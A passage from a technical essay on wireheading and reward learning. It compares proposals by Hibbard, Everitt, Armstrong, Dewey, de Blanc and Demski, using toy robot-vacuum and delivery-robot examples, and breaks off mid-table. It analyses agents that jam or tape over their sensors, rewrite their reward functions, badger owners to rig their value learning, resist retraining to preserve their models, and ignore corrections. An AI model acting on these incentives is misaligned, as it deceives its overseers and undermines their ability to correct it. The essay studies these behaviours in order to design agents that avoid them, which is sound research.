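q₀ = argmax_q  P(h | q) · 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

P(h | q) is the probability that the program q would have returned the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Ring and Orseau's agents keep a weighted mixture of deterministic programs. Hibbard's agent keeps a single program that can make random choices, because he thinks this describes a random world more simply than a mixture does.

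Suppose one program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A second program, which tosses a fair coin, gives them 0.125. If the second program is 10 bits shorter, its prior weight is 1,024 times as large, so the agent adopts it as its model. After 40 observations, 32 of them 1s, the first program gives the observations about 2,200 times the probability that the second does. This outweighs the difference in prior weight, so the first program becomes the agent's model.

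The chosen program q₀ has internal states, such as variables for where the dust is. Several sequences of internal states, each written z, could lie behind the same history. In the second step, the agent averages over them:

```
u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)
```

Here u_q₀ is the score for a history together with one sequence of internal states. Suppose a vacuum's utility is 1 when the kitchen is clean and 0 otherwise. If q₀ implies a 90% chance that the kitchen is clean, given everything the vacuum has done and observed, then u(h) is 0.9. This number replaces the reward in the usual recursion.

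Everitt and Hutter's method for turning a utility over world states into a utility over histories takes the same kind of average, but uses the true environment's probabilities. Hibbard instead uses the learned model, which the agent has. His utility can also distinguish cases that AIXI can't, such as the spotless house and the filthy one that produced the same percepts, because the programs for the two houses have different internal states.

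No known algorithm finds the best program exactly. Hibbard suggests searching a limited set of programs, such as those whose length in bits is at most the number of steps in the history, or using existing methods for learning probabilistic models. With either approach, a computer can calculate the utility in finite time.

The agent has no model when its designers switch it on, so it can't use this utility yet. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment until some step M, when it switches to the model-based function. The agent can set M itself by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In most real settings it should keep learning after that, and Hibbard suggests alternating between the two functions.

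### A bit that changes every four steps

Hibbard supports his proposal with two small worlds in which the agent has a delusion box. In one of them, a bit s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. Two other bits count the steps without error, so an agent that has learned the program always knows when the next change is due. Each action has three parts: a guess g, a switch b that turns the delusion box on, and a bit c for the box to display.

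```
observation:  o_t = c_t if the switch b_t is on, otherwise s_t
utility:      1 if g_(t−1) = s_t, otherwise 0
```

The agent thus gets utility for correctly guessing the next value of s. With the switch off, it sees the current value, which stays the same three times out of four, making its guess right. Otherwise, s takes a fresh value and the guess is right with probability ½. The average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½) / 4 = 0.875. If the agent leaves the switch on forever, it sees only the bits it wrote itself, and each guess is right half the time. Its average utility falls to 0.5, so it does not choose permanent self-delusion.

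If the utility compares the guess with the observation o_t instead of s_t, the agent can turn on the switch, set c_t to its guess from the previous step, and receive 1 at every step. This is more than 0.875, so the agent would delude itself.

The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value of s before it guesses the next one. In the general framework at the start of Hibbard's paper, the agent acts before it observes in each step. It would then also have to guess blindly on the step after each change, which would lower the average to 0.75. This is still clearly higher than the average without honest observation.

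Hibbard compares constant watching with permanent delusion, but the agent could also look once in every four steps and leave the box on for the other three. The averages then depend on when it looks (again assuming that it sees the current value before guessing):

| When the agent looks | Average utility |
|---|---|
| At every step | 0.875 |
| Only when s takes its new value | 0.875 |
| Only one step later | 0.75 |
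| Only two steps later | 0.625 |
| Never | 0.5 |

An agent that looks at the right moment loses nothing by using the box for the remaining three steps. Under this utility function, the agent has a reason to look only when looking improves a later guess.

In Hibbard's other example, the world has three hidden bits, and the agent can see two of them. At each step, one of the visible bits takes a value computed from the other two, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent receives 1 when its guess matches the bit it never sees. That bit always copies the value that the noisy bit had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching is always right. If the agent turns on the box for one step, it has to predict the noisy bit, and its next guess is right with probability 0.99. After about a hundred steps with the box on, accumulated errors reduce its accuracy to about 66%,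 and it keeps falling toward 50%.

This example also shows how an agent could learn that the world is different from its observations. Unless noise intervenes, the two visible bits repeat a seven-step cycle, but they have only four combinations, too few to store the position in the cycle. When the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped. Something the agent doesn't observe must therefore be storing the position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 candidate combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

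### Telling a jammed sensor from a dusty floor

Suppose a vacuum's utility is the dust it removes according to its model. In that model, a sensor jammed with fluff reads 1 whatever the state of the floor, so these readings don't change the vacuum's beliefs about dust. The vacuum therefore ranks its options as in the "dust removed" column of the first section's table and keeps cleaning.

Dewey's designers had to write a utility function that recognized every series of movements that jams the sensor, whereas Hibbard's designers rely on the learned model to predict which movements do so. The model may predict that a route past the sofa will make the readings useless even if no one has listed that route.

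The model may be wrong about the fluff, however. Suppose the vacuum brushed against fluff by accident and its sensor has read 1 ever since. One program explains this by a blocked sensor, and another by thick dust that has appeared all over the house. Both programs predict the same readings as long as the sensor stays blocked, so the vacuum adopts the shorter one. If that is the thick-dust program, its model will wrongly show it removing a lot of dust. Its utility will be high, and it will have a reason to go back to the fluff if its readings ever drop.

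The owner can help by wiping the sensor. The hall's readings then return to 0.6 and the kitchen's to their old level. The thick-dust program needs extra clauses to account for this, and with enough such episodes the blocked-sensor program overtakes it.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) rely on a similar condition in their grid with fake diamonds. The agent begins with a clear view and can clear it again later. A model trained to predict future observations will therefore predict better if it keeps track of the real diamonds behind the fake ones.

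### When looking is worth something

Hibbard's general argument is that his agents won't delude themselves because they need accurate estimates of the hidden state to maximize utility, and they have to keep observing to get those estimates. He presents this as a demonstration by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

In both examples the agent is rewarded directly for accurate guesses. Most goals don't reward accuracy itself. A robot vacuum whose goal is a clean kitchen gains nothing just by becoming surer whether the kitchen is clean, because the possible good and bad findings average out to what it already expected. Observation helps such an agent only if it leads to better actions.

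The vacuum in the first section, which was sure of 0.6 per step in the hall but didn't know whether its kitchen gave 1 or 0, shows how much a working sensor can be worth. With ten steps left and a working sensor, it tries the kitchen first and expects 7.7 in total. If the sensor is blocked, it can't find out which kitchen it has, so it stays in the hall and expects 6. If clearing the sensor takes one step, it still expects 6.9 from the remaining nine, so it has a reason to clear the fluff or let its owner do so. The vacuum that scored its readings instead hid from an owner who came to clean the sensor.

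Once the vacuum has an accurate model of its kitchen, it no longer has that reason to keep its sensor working, because it can plan the remaining steps without readings. Hibbard concedes that in deterministic worlds, an agent with an accurate model no longer places a higher value on continuing to observe. Such an agent still gains nothing from a false reading, but it wouldn't give up a single step to keep its sensor working.

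Such indifference is risky. The agent plans with one program and gives no weight to the others, so it assigns no value to checking whether its program is right. If someone moves a dusty carpet into the hall, a vacuum that treats its model as complete may never notice. Hibbard's periods of renewed training address this, since the training function rewards learning whether or not the model predicts any use for it.

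Hibbard writes that, in a changing world, model-based utility may lead agents to increase their ability to observe their surroundings. He presents this as an advantage, though the owner of a robot vacuum might object if it tried to acquire more cameras.

### Changing the utility function or the model

An agent that doesn't gain from deluding itself might rewrite its utility function so that it would. Hibbard proves that it won't under three conditions:

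- The agent discounts the future by a constant factor at each step.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent switches to a new program only for a strict gain.

The proof resembles the later one by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, who dropped the condition about strict gains. Switching to a new policy could be strictly better only if that policy were worth more than the present one after some possible observation. But the present policy already picks the best combination of action and next policy after that observation, so no switch is strictly better.

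The proof doesn't depend on the utility being model-based, so it also applies to other utility functions. The condition about the environment excludes a vacuum that receives updates from its manufacturer.

Hibbard argues that the proof doesn't stop the agent from improving its model. The agent can't judge a better model by looking forward, because its present model makes the forecasts, so it has to judge models by looking back at the history, as the formula for q₀ does. Learning is therefore built into the agent and doesn't count as self-modification. Hibbard also wants the agent's model of the environment to cover the agent's own machinery. In his later *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, the history includes values that the agent computed from its past interactions, so the learned model must predict those as well.

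Everitt and colleagues treat the learned model as something an agent may be able to influence. In their version of Hibbard's idea, the reward function receives a belief state B_t. This is a summary of the history that contains what the agent needs to predict future observations, such as a list of probabilities over hidden states or the internal state of a neural network. An agent that chooses at step k maximizes

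```
expected value of  Σ R(B_t; Θ_k)

with each B_t computed by the predictive model in use at step k
```

The observations matter only because they keep the agent's beliefs accurate. As before, Θ_k is the reward function in force when the agent chooses.

Two predictive models can represent the same belief differently, so replacing one with the other can reverse an agent's goal. Suppose the vacuum's model represents a 90% chance that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number. If the manufacturer installs a new model that lists the probabilities in the opposite order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and gives a reward of 0.1, while a 90% chance that the floor is dirty gives 0.9.

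Designers again have to decide whether the planner considers such changes or ignores them. Everitt and colleagues make two claims about this, both for a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their Claim 8 says that a time-inconsistency-considering agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model, because a later self with a different model may work toward something else. The path in the diagram runs

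```
a_1 → model at step 2 → a_2 → belief at step 3 → reward at step 3
```

where the model in use at step 1 computes the belief at step 3. The agent could also protect its objective by making sure that every change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. Otherwise it has a reason to resist new training, even training that would make its predictions more accurate.

According to Claim 9, a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing the predictive model. This holds only if the designers also make the agent assume that its later selves won't use the later models as information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might want a certain model because of the information it contains. The vacuum that ignores time inconsistency accepts the manufacturer's new model and then starts to prefer dirty floors, so the manufacturer must change the reward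 function at the same time to prevent this.

### Finding John Smith in the model

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, even an agent that doesn't tamper with its model may collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They take some comfort from Claim 9, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between world states and belief states, so people can interpret the beliefs at least in principle.

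The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A belief state summarizes the history, so it can't hold more information than the history does. If no observation could show whether the kitchen is clean, the model need not keep track of it. Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the agent only when its beliefs make it clear that it has finished, which gives it a reason to find out.

The designers of Hibbard's agent face the same difficulty earlier, because they must write the utility function before the model exists. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can define utility directly on its states. Hibbard says that a model-based utility is impossible if they know nothing about the environment. He places the physical world between these cases, because designers know that it contains people, buildings and pollutants. They can therefore write specifications for the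 agent to match to structures in whatever model it learns.

Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification of John Smith might contain a name and address, a physical description and recordings. The agent must find a structure in its model that fits the specification, then the part of that structure that represents health. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps exploring. Several structures may fit, and the match may change as the model improves. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist but does not describe one. The problem does not arise in the small worlds, where a phrase such as "the variable that is not observed" refers to only one bit.

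A related problem arises if the agent's goal fits its model of the world and the agent then learns a better model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving the goal no longer well defined. AIXI avoids such crises because its possible percepts stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc still rejects that solution because designers care about changes in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy.

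He proposes to translate the utility function with a map φ, which assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations after translation. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

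De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the agent's original goal.

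Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The middle cell gets 0.5 because no cell in the old model corresponds to it, and I doubt the agent's designers would have a firm view on whether that value is right.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models that share the same sensors and motors, and it is impractical for large ones. The search also found several different solutions, so its result depends on where it starts.

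A classifier is another way to connect a goal to a learned model. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) examines an agent that first learns a model of the world purely by prediction. It separately learns a classifier that determines from the model's state whether the goal holds. People train the classifier on labeled examples, such as cases of building a bridge and cases of not building one.

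If the agent considers playing a film of a bridge in front of its own camera, the classifier should reject the plan because the model contains no physical bridge, even if the designers didn't foresee this trick. The design also offers a response to ontological crises, since the agent can retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever its model changes.

Demski objects that because people supplied the labels, the hypothesis that a bridge means "one of the situations that people recorded and labeled as a bridge for this system" fits the data at least as well as the intended meaning. Suppose a vacuum's owner labels 200 scenes as clean or dirty and makes 3 mistakes. A classifier for real cleanliness matches 197 of the labels, while one for "the owner labeled this clean" matches all 200. An agent using the second classifier would care about the labeling process, which reflects the state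 of the floor only when the owner labels correctly.

More labels don't help, because no example can be labeled both positive and negative. A preference for short classifiers might favor the intended one, but "clean" may not have a short description in terms of the variables the model has learned. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds that contain bridges but no labelers, where the two hypotheses disagree. People could judge such cases only if the agent could explain its learned model to them, which is itself a hard problem.

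There may also be no good translation. In *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Demski discusses a post by John Wentworth, who argued that human values depend on hidden variables in people's models of the world. Demski's example is depression, which people treat as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with the more detailed model might have no variable for depression. If people asked it to eliminate depression, it should not try to convince them that depression is gone, but it would perform poorly if it had to use their cruder model.

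Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski doubts that the best available translation is always good enough, and would like an agent to fail gracefully when no good one exists. De Blanc's procedure has this problem, since it returns a map however large the remaining mismatch is. Designers could reject maps whose mismatch exceeds some limit, but they would have to choose that limit.

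Demski would instead have the agent use whichever models people believe track the things they care about. People can trust another model to do this better than their own. A patient may accept that a research psychologist understands depression better than they do, even though the patient couldn't follow the psychologist's theory.

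## Reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

In Demski's proposal, people first label examples, and the agent then acts on the classifier it has learned from them. Daniel Dewey's value learner keeps learning its goal while it acts. It treats a reward or an instruction as information about the goal, much as a dust reading is information about the floor.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey replaces the fixed function U of his observation-utility maximizer with an average over candidate utility functions. If h_m is the whole history up to the last step, the value learner chooses

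```
a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ  [ Σ_U P(U | h_m) · U(h_m) ] · W
```

P(U | h_m) is the probability that the agent would assign to the candidate utility function U at the end of the history h_m. The agent therefore scores each possible future using the beliefs it would hold at the end of that future, rather than its current beliefs.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum reply to Dewey, points out that a value learner's expected utility, the sum of U(h) P(U | h) over candidate utility functions U, is a function of the history h alone. A value learner is therefore also an observation-utility maximizer, and whether it manipulates its own learning depends on the designers' rule for P(U | h).

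Suppose the robot vacuum assigns probability ½ each to "the owner wants a clean hall" and "the owner wants a clean kitchen". Cleaning the hall, the easier job, earns 10 if the owner wants the hall clean. Cleaning the kitchen earns 4 if the owner wants the kitchen clean, and cleaning the wrong room earns nothing. Before it starts, the vacuum can ask the owner, who answers correctly nine times in ten. It can also badger the owner into saying "hall" regardless of what the owner wants. The table compares two rules for P(U | h), Bayes' rule and believing whatever the owner said last.

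| Before cleaning | Expected utility, Bayes' rule | Expected utility, believing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Ask honestly | 6.3 | 7 |
| Badger the owner | 5 | 10 |

Under Bayes' rule, an honest answer raises the vacuum's belief in the named room to 0.9. The two answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected value of ½ · 9 + ½ · 3.6 = 6.3. A badgered owner would say "hall" under either hypothesis, so the answer leaves the vacuum's belief at ½, and the expected value is 5. Under the other rule, badgering makes the vacuum certain that the easy goal is the right one.

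The Bayesian vacuum can't expect to shift its belief because of an identity that holds for any action a:

```
Σ_o P(o | ha) · P(U | hao)  =  P(U | ha)  =  P(U | h)
```

The left side is the belief in U that the agent expects to have after acting. The first step follows from the probability axioms. The second assumes that the action alone gives no evidence about U. An honest answer moves the belief in the hall up or down by 0.4 with equal probability, so the expected belief remains ½. Always believing the answer violates the identity, because the vacuum knows in advance what a badgered owner will say but does not yet believe it.

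The Bayesian vacuum still benefits from asking, because it can then make a better-informed choice of room. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related result for agents that are unsure of their own values. Under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values has strictly positive expected utility.

Dewey's protection therefore depends on the designers deriving P(U | h) from the same probability distribution that the agent uses to predict the world. If they instead write an update rule by hand, such as one that trains a network on people's labels, the protection may fail. The forum reply suggests testing whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains, as would the vacuum that believes the latest answer.

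### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) examines such failures using an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent gives probability ½ to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is correct.

In the naive version, the agent scores its later actions with its present mixture of values. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which the mixture scores at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which the mixture scores at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it avoids the question. This is the time-inconsistency-considering agent again, which predicts that its values will change and resists the change. Dewey's equation scores each outcome with the later values, so asking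 is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2, and the agent asks. (In a footnote, Armstrong complains that Dewey nevertheless mixes the two approaches where the agent can't observe which of several worlds it is in.)

The sophisticated version is harder to spot. The agent scores outcomes with its later values but has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so three deaths are worth 1.5. It again avoids asking, this time because its beliefs are inconsistent. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake", and trusts the answer, should already believe it.

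As a remedy, Armstrong proposes a principle he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any utility function. This principle makes the identity from the vacuum example a requirement on the learning rule.

He then shows that this requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option, and will learn which is which before it chooses. Cake and death are equally likely to be the right option, so it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the hard option, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. The statement favors neither cake nor death, so the probability of each stays at ½ and the requirement is met. But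 the statement has linked the agent's values to a fact about the world, namely which option is hard to make.

Armstrong therefore requires the principle to hold conditional on every fact. Given that death is easy, for example, the agent must assign the same probability to "death is right" whether or not it listens. He concedes that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. A single probability distribution over worlds and utility functions satisfies the condition if the agent's actions affect neither the correct function nor the fact in question. The difficulty is getting such a distribution from real feedback. He returned to the principle's limits in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016). In a comment there, Ryan Carey noted that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same principle,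 under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns the principle into a restriction on the agent's actions. In its model, a person or program with the true utility function observes the state of the world s and outputs an inner reward, the true utility of s. The agent receives r = d_s(inner reward), where the delusion function d_s is part of the state. This function leaves the inner reward unchanged if the sensor works, but might turn every inner reward into 1 if the agent has jammed the sensor.

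The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts which state an action leads to and which reward will arrive there. C is a distribution over utility functions, and it implies its own probabilities for the reward in each state, on the assumption that the sensor is honest. The agent scores an action by

```
V(a) = Σ_s Σ_r Σ_u  B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)
```

Without a restriction, this agent is a standard reinforcement learner. Once it has received reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function except those with u(s) = r. It therefore expects a utility of exactly r from the state, so it gains from forging the reward.

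The paper illustrates this with a chess agent that gives probability ⅔ to a utility function that dislikes losing and ⅓ to one that likes losing. The agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0 under both functions, or a lost one, worth −1 under the first and +1 under the second. It can also choose any delusion function, so it can lose and set its sensor to +1. That reward rules out the first function and makes the lost position appear to be worth 1, so the agent has changed the evidence to favor the less likely goal, which is easier to reach.

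The restriction allows an action only if B and C assign the same probability to every reward, in every state that the action might lead to. In the lost position, the probabilities are:

| Source of the prediction | Reward −1 | Reward +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility functions (C) | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| World model (B), honest sensor | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| World model (B), sensor set to +1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row doesn't match the first, so the agent may not take the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that for allowed actions, the score reduces to

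```
V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u  B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)
```

in which r no longer appears. Losing honestly is now worth ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn, because the restriction limits only how it expects its beliefs to move before the reward arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

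Designers only have to compare two probabilities. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, as they did for Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, or find the sensor inside the agent's representation of the world. Everitt and Hutter tested this on a toy problem with 20 states, in which an agent could combine any of five situations with an accurate sensor, an inverted one, or one stuck at the lowest or highest reward. The standard learner always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent was allowed only the accurate sensor. Both agents could move to any state and knew what each would do, so the experiment mainly confirms the algebra.

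The approach has several costs:

- The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Extending it to a sequence of actions was left for later work.
- B and C must agree wherever the sensor is honest. Designers can derive C from B if they know some states where the sensor certainly works, and in the toy problem two well-chosen states were enough for ten utility functions. They may not find a C that fits in a richer world.
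- The test must hold for every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. If every route through the hall carries a one-in-a-million risk of fluff blocking the sensor, the vacuum may have no allowed action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold only on average.
- The agent has no incentive to delude itself, but it could still do so by accident. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, because both utility functions predict 0 there.
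- Some candidate functions may value delusion directly. A function that assigns each state the reward the sensor would report there fits every observation, honest or not, so evidence can never rule it out. Designers have to exclude it or give it a very low prior.

### When the reward function is a fact about the world

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties a learning process should have. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function the agent expects, on average, to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent's experience can reveal it but not alter it.

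Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to want and adopts the answer for good. Wanting to be a banker yields 10, and wanting to be a doctor yields 1. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Child's belief | Property of the learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with probability ½ | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |
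| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the second case, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask, since each parent says "banker" half the time. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career, so there was no existing fact about the career for the child to discover.

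A chess example shows how an agent can exploit the difference. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has probability ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. As with the hard and easy options in Armstrong's earlier paper, the swap leaves the average belief the same but changes its link to other facts.

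Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a sure loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose badgering the owner always loses the vacuum 2 points. If the vacuum believes the latest answer, it expects 8 points from badgering and then cleaning the hall, but only 7 from asking an honest question. Yet cleaning the hall without badgering would have earned 2 points more, whichever room the owner wanted.

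"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that every uninfluenceable reward-learning process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

### Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of building an uninfluenceable process. The current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of Σ R(s_t; Θ_k), and both designs replace Θ_k with another function:

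```
Direct learning:                 expected value of  Σ R(s_t; Θ_*)
Counterfactual reward function:  expected value of  Σ R(s_t; Θ̃_t)
```

Θ_* is the intended reward function. A direct learner never observes it, but infers it from data the user provides, such as ratings, instructions or demonstrations. At least in principle, the learner needs no implemented reward function. Θ̃_t is the reward function that would have been in force at step t if the agent had followed a fixed policy, π_safe, which the designers choose because it has little influence on the user. A counterfactual agent uses Θ̃_t to score what actually happens. Everitt and colleagues take this idea partly from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

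In the causal influence diagram for direct learning, the user's data at step 2 can affect a reward only by way of the agent's next action:

```
a_1 → data at step 2 → a_2 → s_3 → reward at step 3, scored by Θ_*
```

The data are therefore useful to the agent only as information for choosing a_2. By Claim 4, a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This holds when the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, reveal nothing about how the world works, and do not themselves enter the reward. By Claim 5, when the implemented reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the counterfactual agent's only possible instrumental goal for that function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual version.

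The direct learner and the counterfactual agent both do well on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the implemented function wrongly rewards rocks until the user corrects it. A direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the task is diamonds, and delivers the diamond. It would not learn from an untrustworthy source if the grid also contained one. The counterfactual agent must first have learned how the user updates the function. If the policy π_safe is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that following it would have led the function to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Neither agent gains by stepping on the tiles that flip the reward parameters, because the flipped function doesn't score its results.

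The counterfactual agent's success depends on π_safe. If the designers had chosen the more obviously harmless policy of standing still, the agent would never have met the user in the counterfactual. The reward function there would still reward rocks, so the agent would deliver rocks instead of the diamond.

Direct learning can also be programmed incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues warn against estimating Θ_* from the data so far and using that estimate to score every simulated future. This produces a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, which sees no value in visiting the user. A direct learner has to calculate what it would learn in each simulated future.

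### Misreading the user

A direct learner needs a likelihood, the probability of each piece of user data under each possible intended function. The agent can learn how the world responds to its actions by comparing predictions with observations. It can't learn the likelihood this way because it never observes the intended function or the rewards that function would give, so the designers have to specify it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cited by Everitt and colleagues, suggest deriving it from the assumption that the user acts roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often. But data the agent has tampered with may not look like a rational user's choices.

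Suppose the designers tell the vacuum that any voice command is right nine times in ten, however it reaches the microphone. The vacuum has a recording of the owner saying "hall" on the telephone. Under this likelihood, playing the recording to itself is as informative as asking the owner, and it saves a trip upstairs. The vacuum isn't trying to deceive itself and thinks either answer is possible. But after it hears "hall" three times, its odds in favor of the hall have risen from 1:1 to 729:1. If the owner then comes down and says "kitchen", the odds fall only to 81:1, so the vacuum ignores the correction. The owner would have to say "kitchen" twice more to bring the odds back to even.

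The vacuum may also have a separate model of the world that correctly predicts what the recording will say. It can then steer its belief on purpose. Playing the recording once is certain to give it a belief of 0.9 in the hall, which is worth 9, compared with 6.3 for asking an honest question. The restriction in value reinforcement learning would detect this mismatch between the feedback the vacuum predicts and the feedback the utility functions imply.

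Even with a correct likelihood, an agent may go too far to get information. A single honest question is worth 6.3 to the vacuum, but a perfectly reliable answer would be worth 7, so the vacuum has a reason to ask again, and to wake the owner if that is quickest. Its objective includes the owner's lost sleep only if the candidate utility functions do. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user, and note that their claims don't rule this out.

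Users make mistakes, so an agent is sometimes right to ignore a correction. A direct learner with a good likelihood will ignore mistaken corrections, but one with a bad likelihood may ignore valid ones, and the user may not be able to tell which is happening.

The counterfactual agent must learn what causes the user's updates, but it doesn't need the designer to specify a likelihood. It can learn this if the same stable causes operate in the actual and the imagined course of events. But it may ignore corrections for a different reason. Suppose π_safe is to stay on the charger, but the vacuum cleans instead and knocks over a vase, and the owner sends an update that penalizes breakages. The owner would never have sent this update if the vacuum had stayed on its charger, so the vacuum has no reason to follow it.

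Both designs can also require a lot of computation, and approximations can bring back the incentives that the exact versions remove. The forum reply to Dewey considers a value learner that looks only N steps ahead. Its next self would also look N steps ahead, but from one step later, so it would plan for a time the current agent ignores. To keep its later selves planning for the same period, the agent has a reason to make the next one look only N − 1 steps ahead, the one after that N − 2, and so on.

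### Combining learning with indifference

Unlike a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, an uninfluenceable learner plans for corrections. If it expects the user to stop wanting diamonds after the first million, it has a reason not to start a diamond-making process that can't be stopped.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong proposed a different way to make an agent accept corrections, by paying it for the change. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new objective is

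```
v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)
```

Suppose the vacuum expects 600 from cleaning the hall under u and 200 from cleaning the kitchen under v. Switching from u to v adds 400, so the vacuum expects 600 either way and has no reason to seek or prevent the switch. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximizes u before the switch and v afterwards. He also notes that it will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and may not maintain the mechanism that updates it.

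Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns the intended function by one of the uninfluenceable methods but ignores possible changes to the learning process, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the learner starts to ignore valid corrections or press the user for answers, the user can install a process that always returns the reward function implemented at the time. From then on the user sets the agent's goal directly, and the agent no longer plans for corrections.

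## The same tampering choices under each model

Applying every design to the same invented problem shows where the designs differ. A delivery robot has ten steps left. In each step that it works, it delivers a parcel to a doorstep with probability 0.8. A camera then photographs the doorstep, the customer takes the parcel in, and the reward function returns 1 if the photo shows a parcel and 0 if it doesn't.

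The robot can also tamper in two ways. It can tape a picture of a parcel over the lens so that every frame shows a parcel, or it can rewrite the reward function to always return 1. Either takes one step, during which the robot delivers nothing and receives no reward. The robot knows all this, nobody undoes the tampering, and the makers want parcels delivered to doorsteps.

### Tape or rewrite

Working for ten steps earns the robot 10 · 0.8 = 8. If it tapes the lens first, it gets 0 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 9. Rewriting the reward function also earns 9, but only for an agent that adds up what the new function returns.

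| What the agent adds up | Work | Tape first | Rewrite first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal (AIXI, the standard learner) | 8 | 9 | 9 | Either tampering |
| Parcel frames, by a fixed utility function | 8 | 9 | 8 | Tapes |
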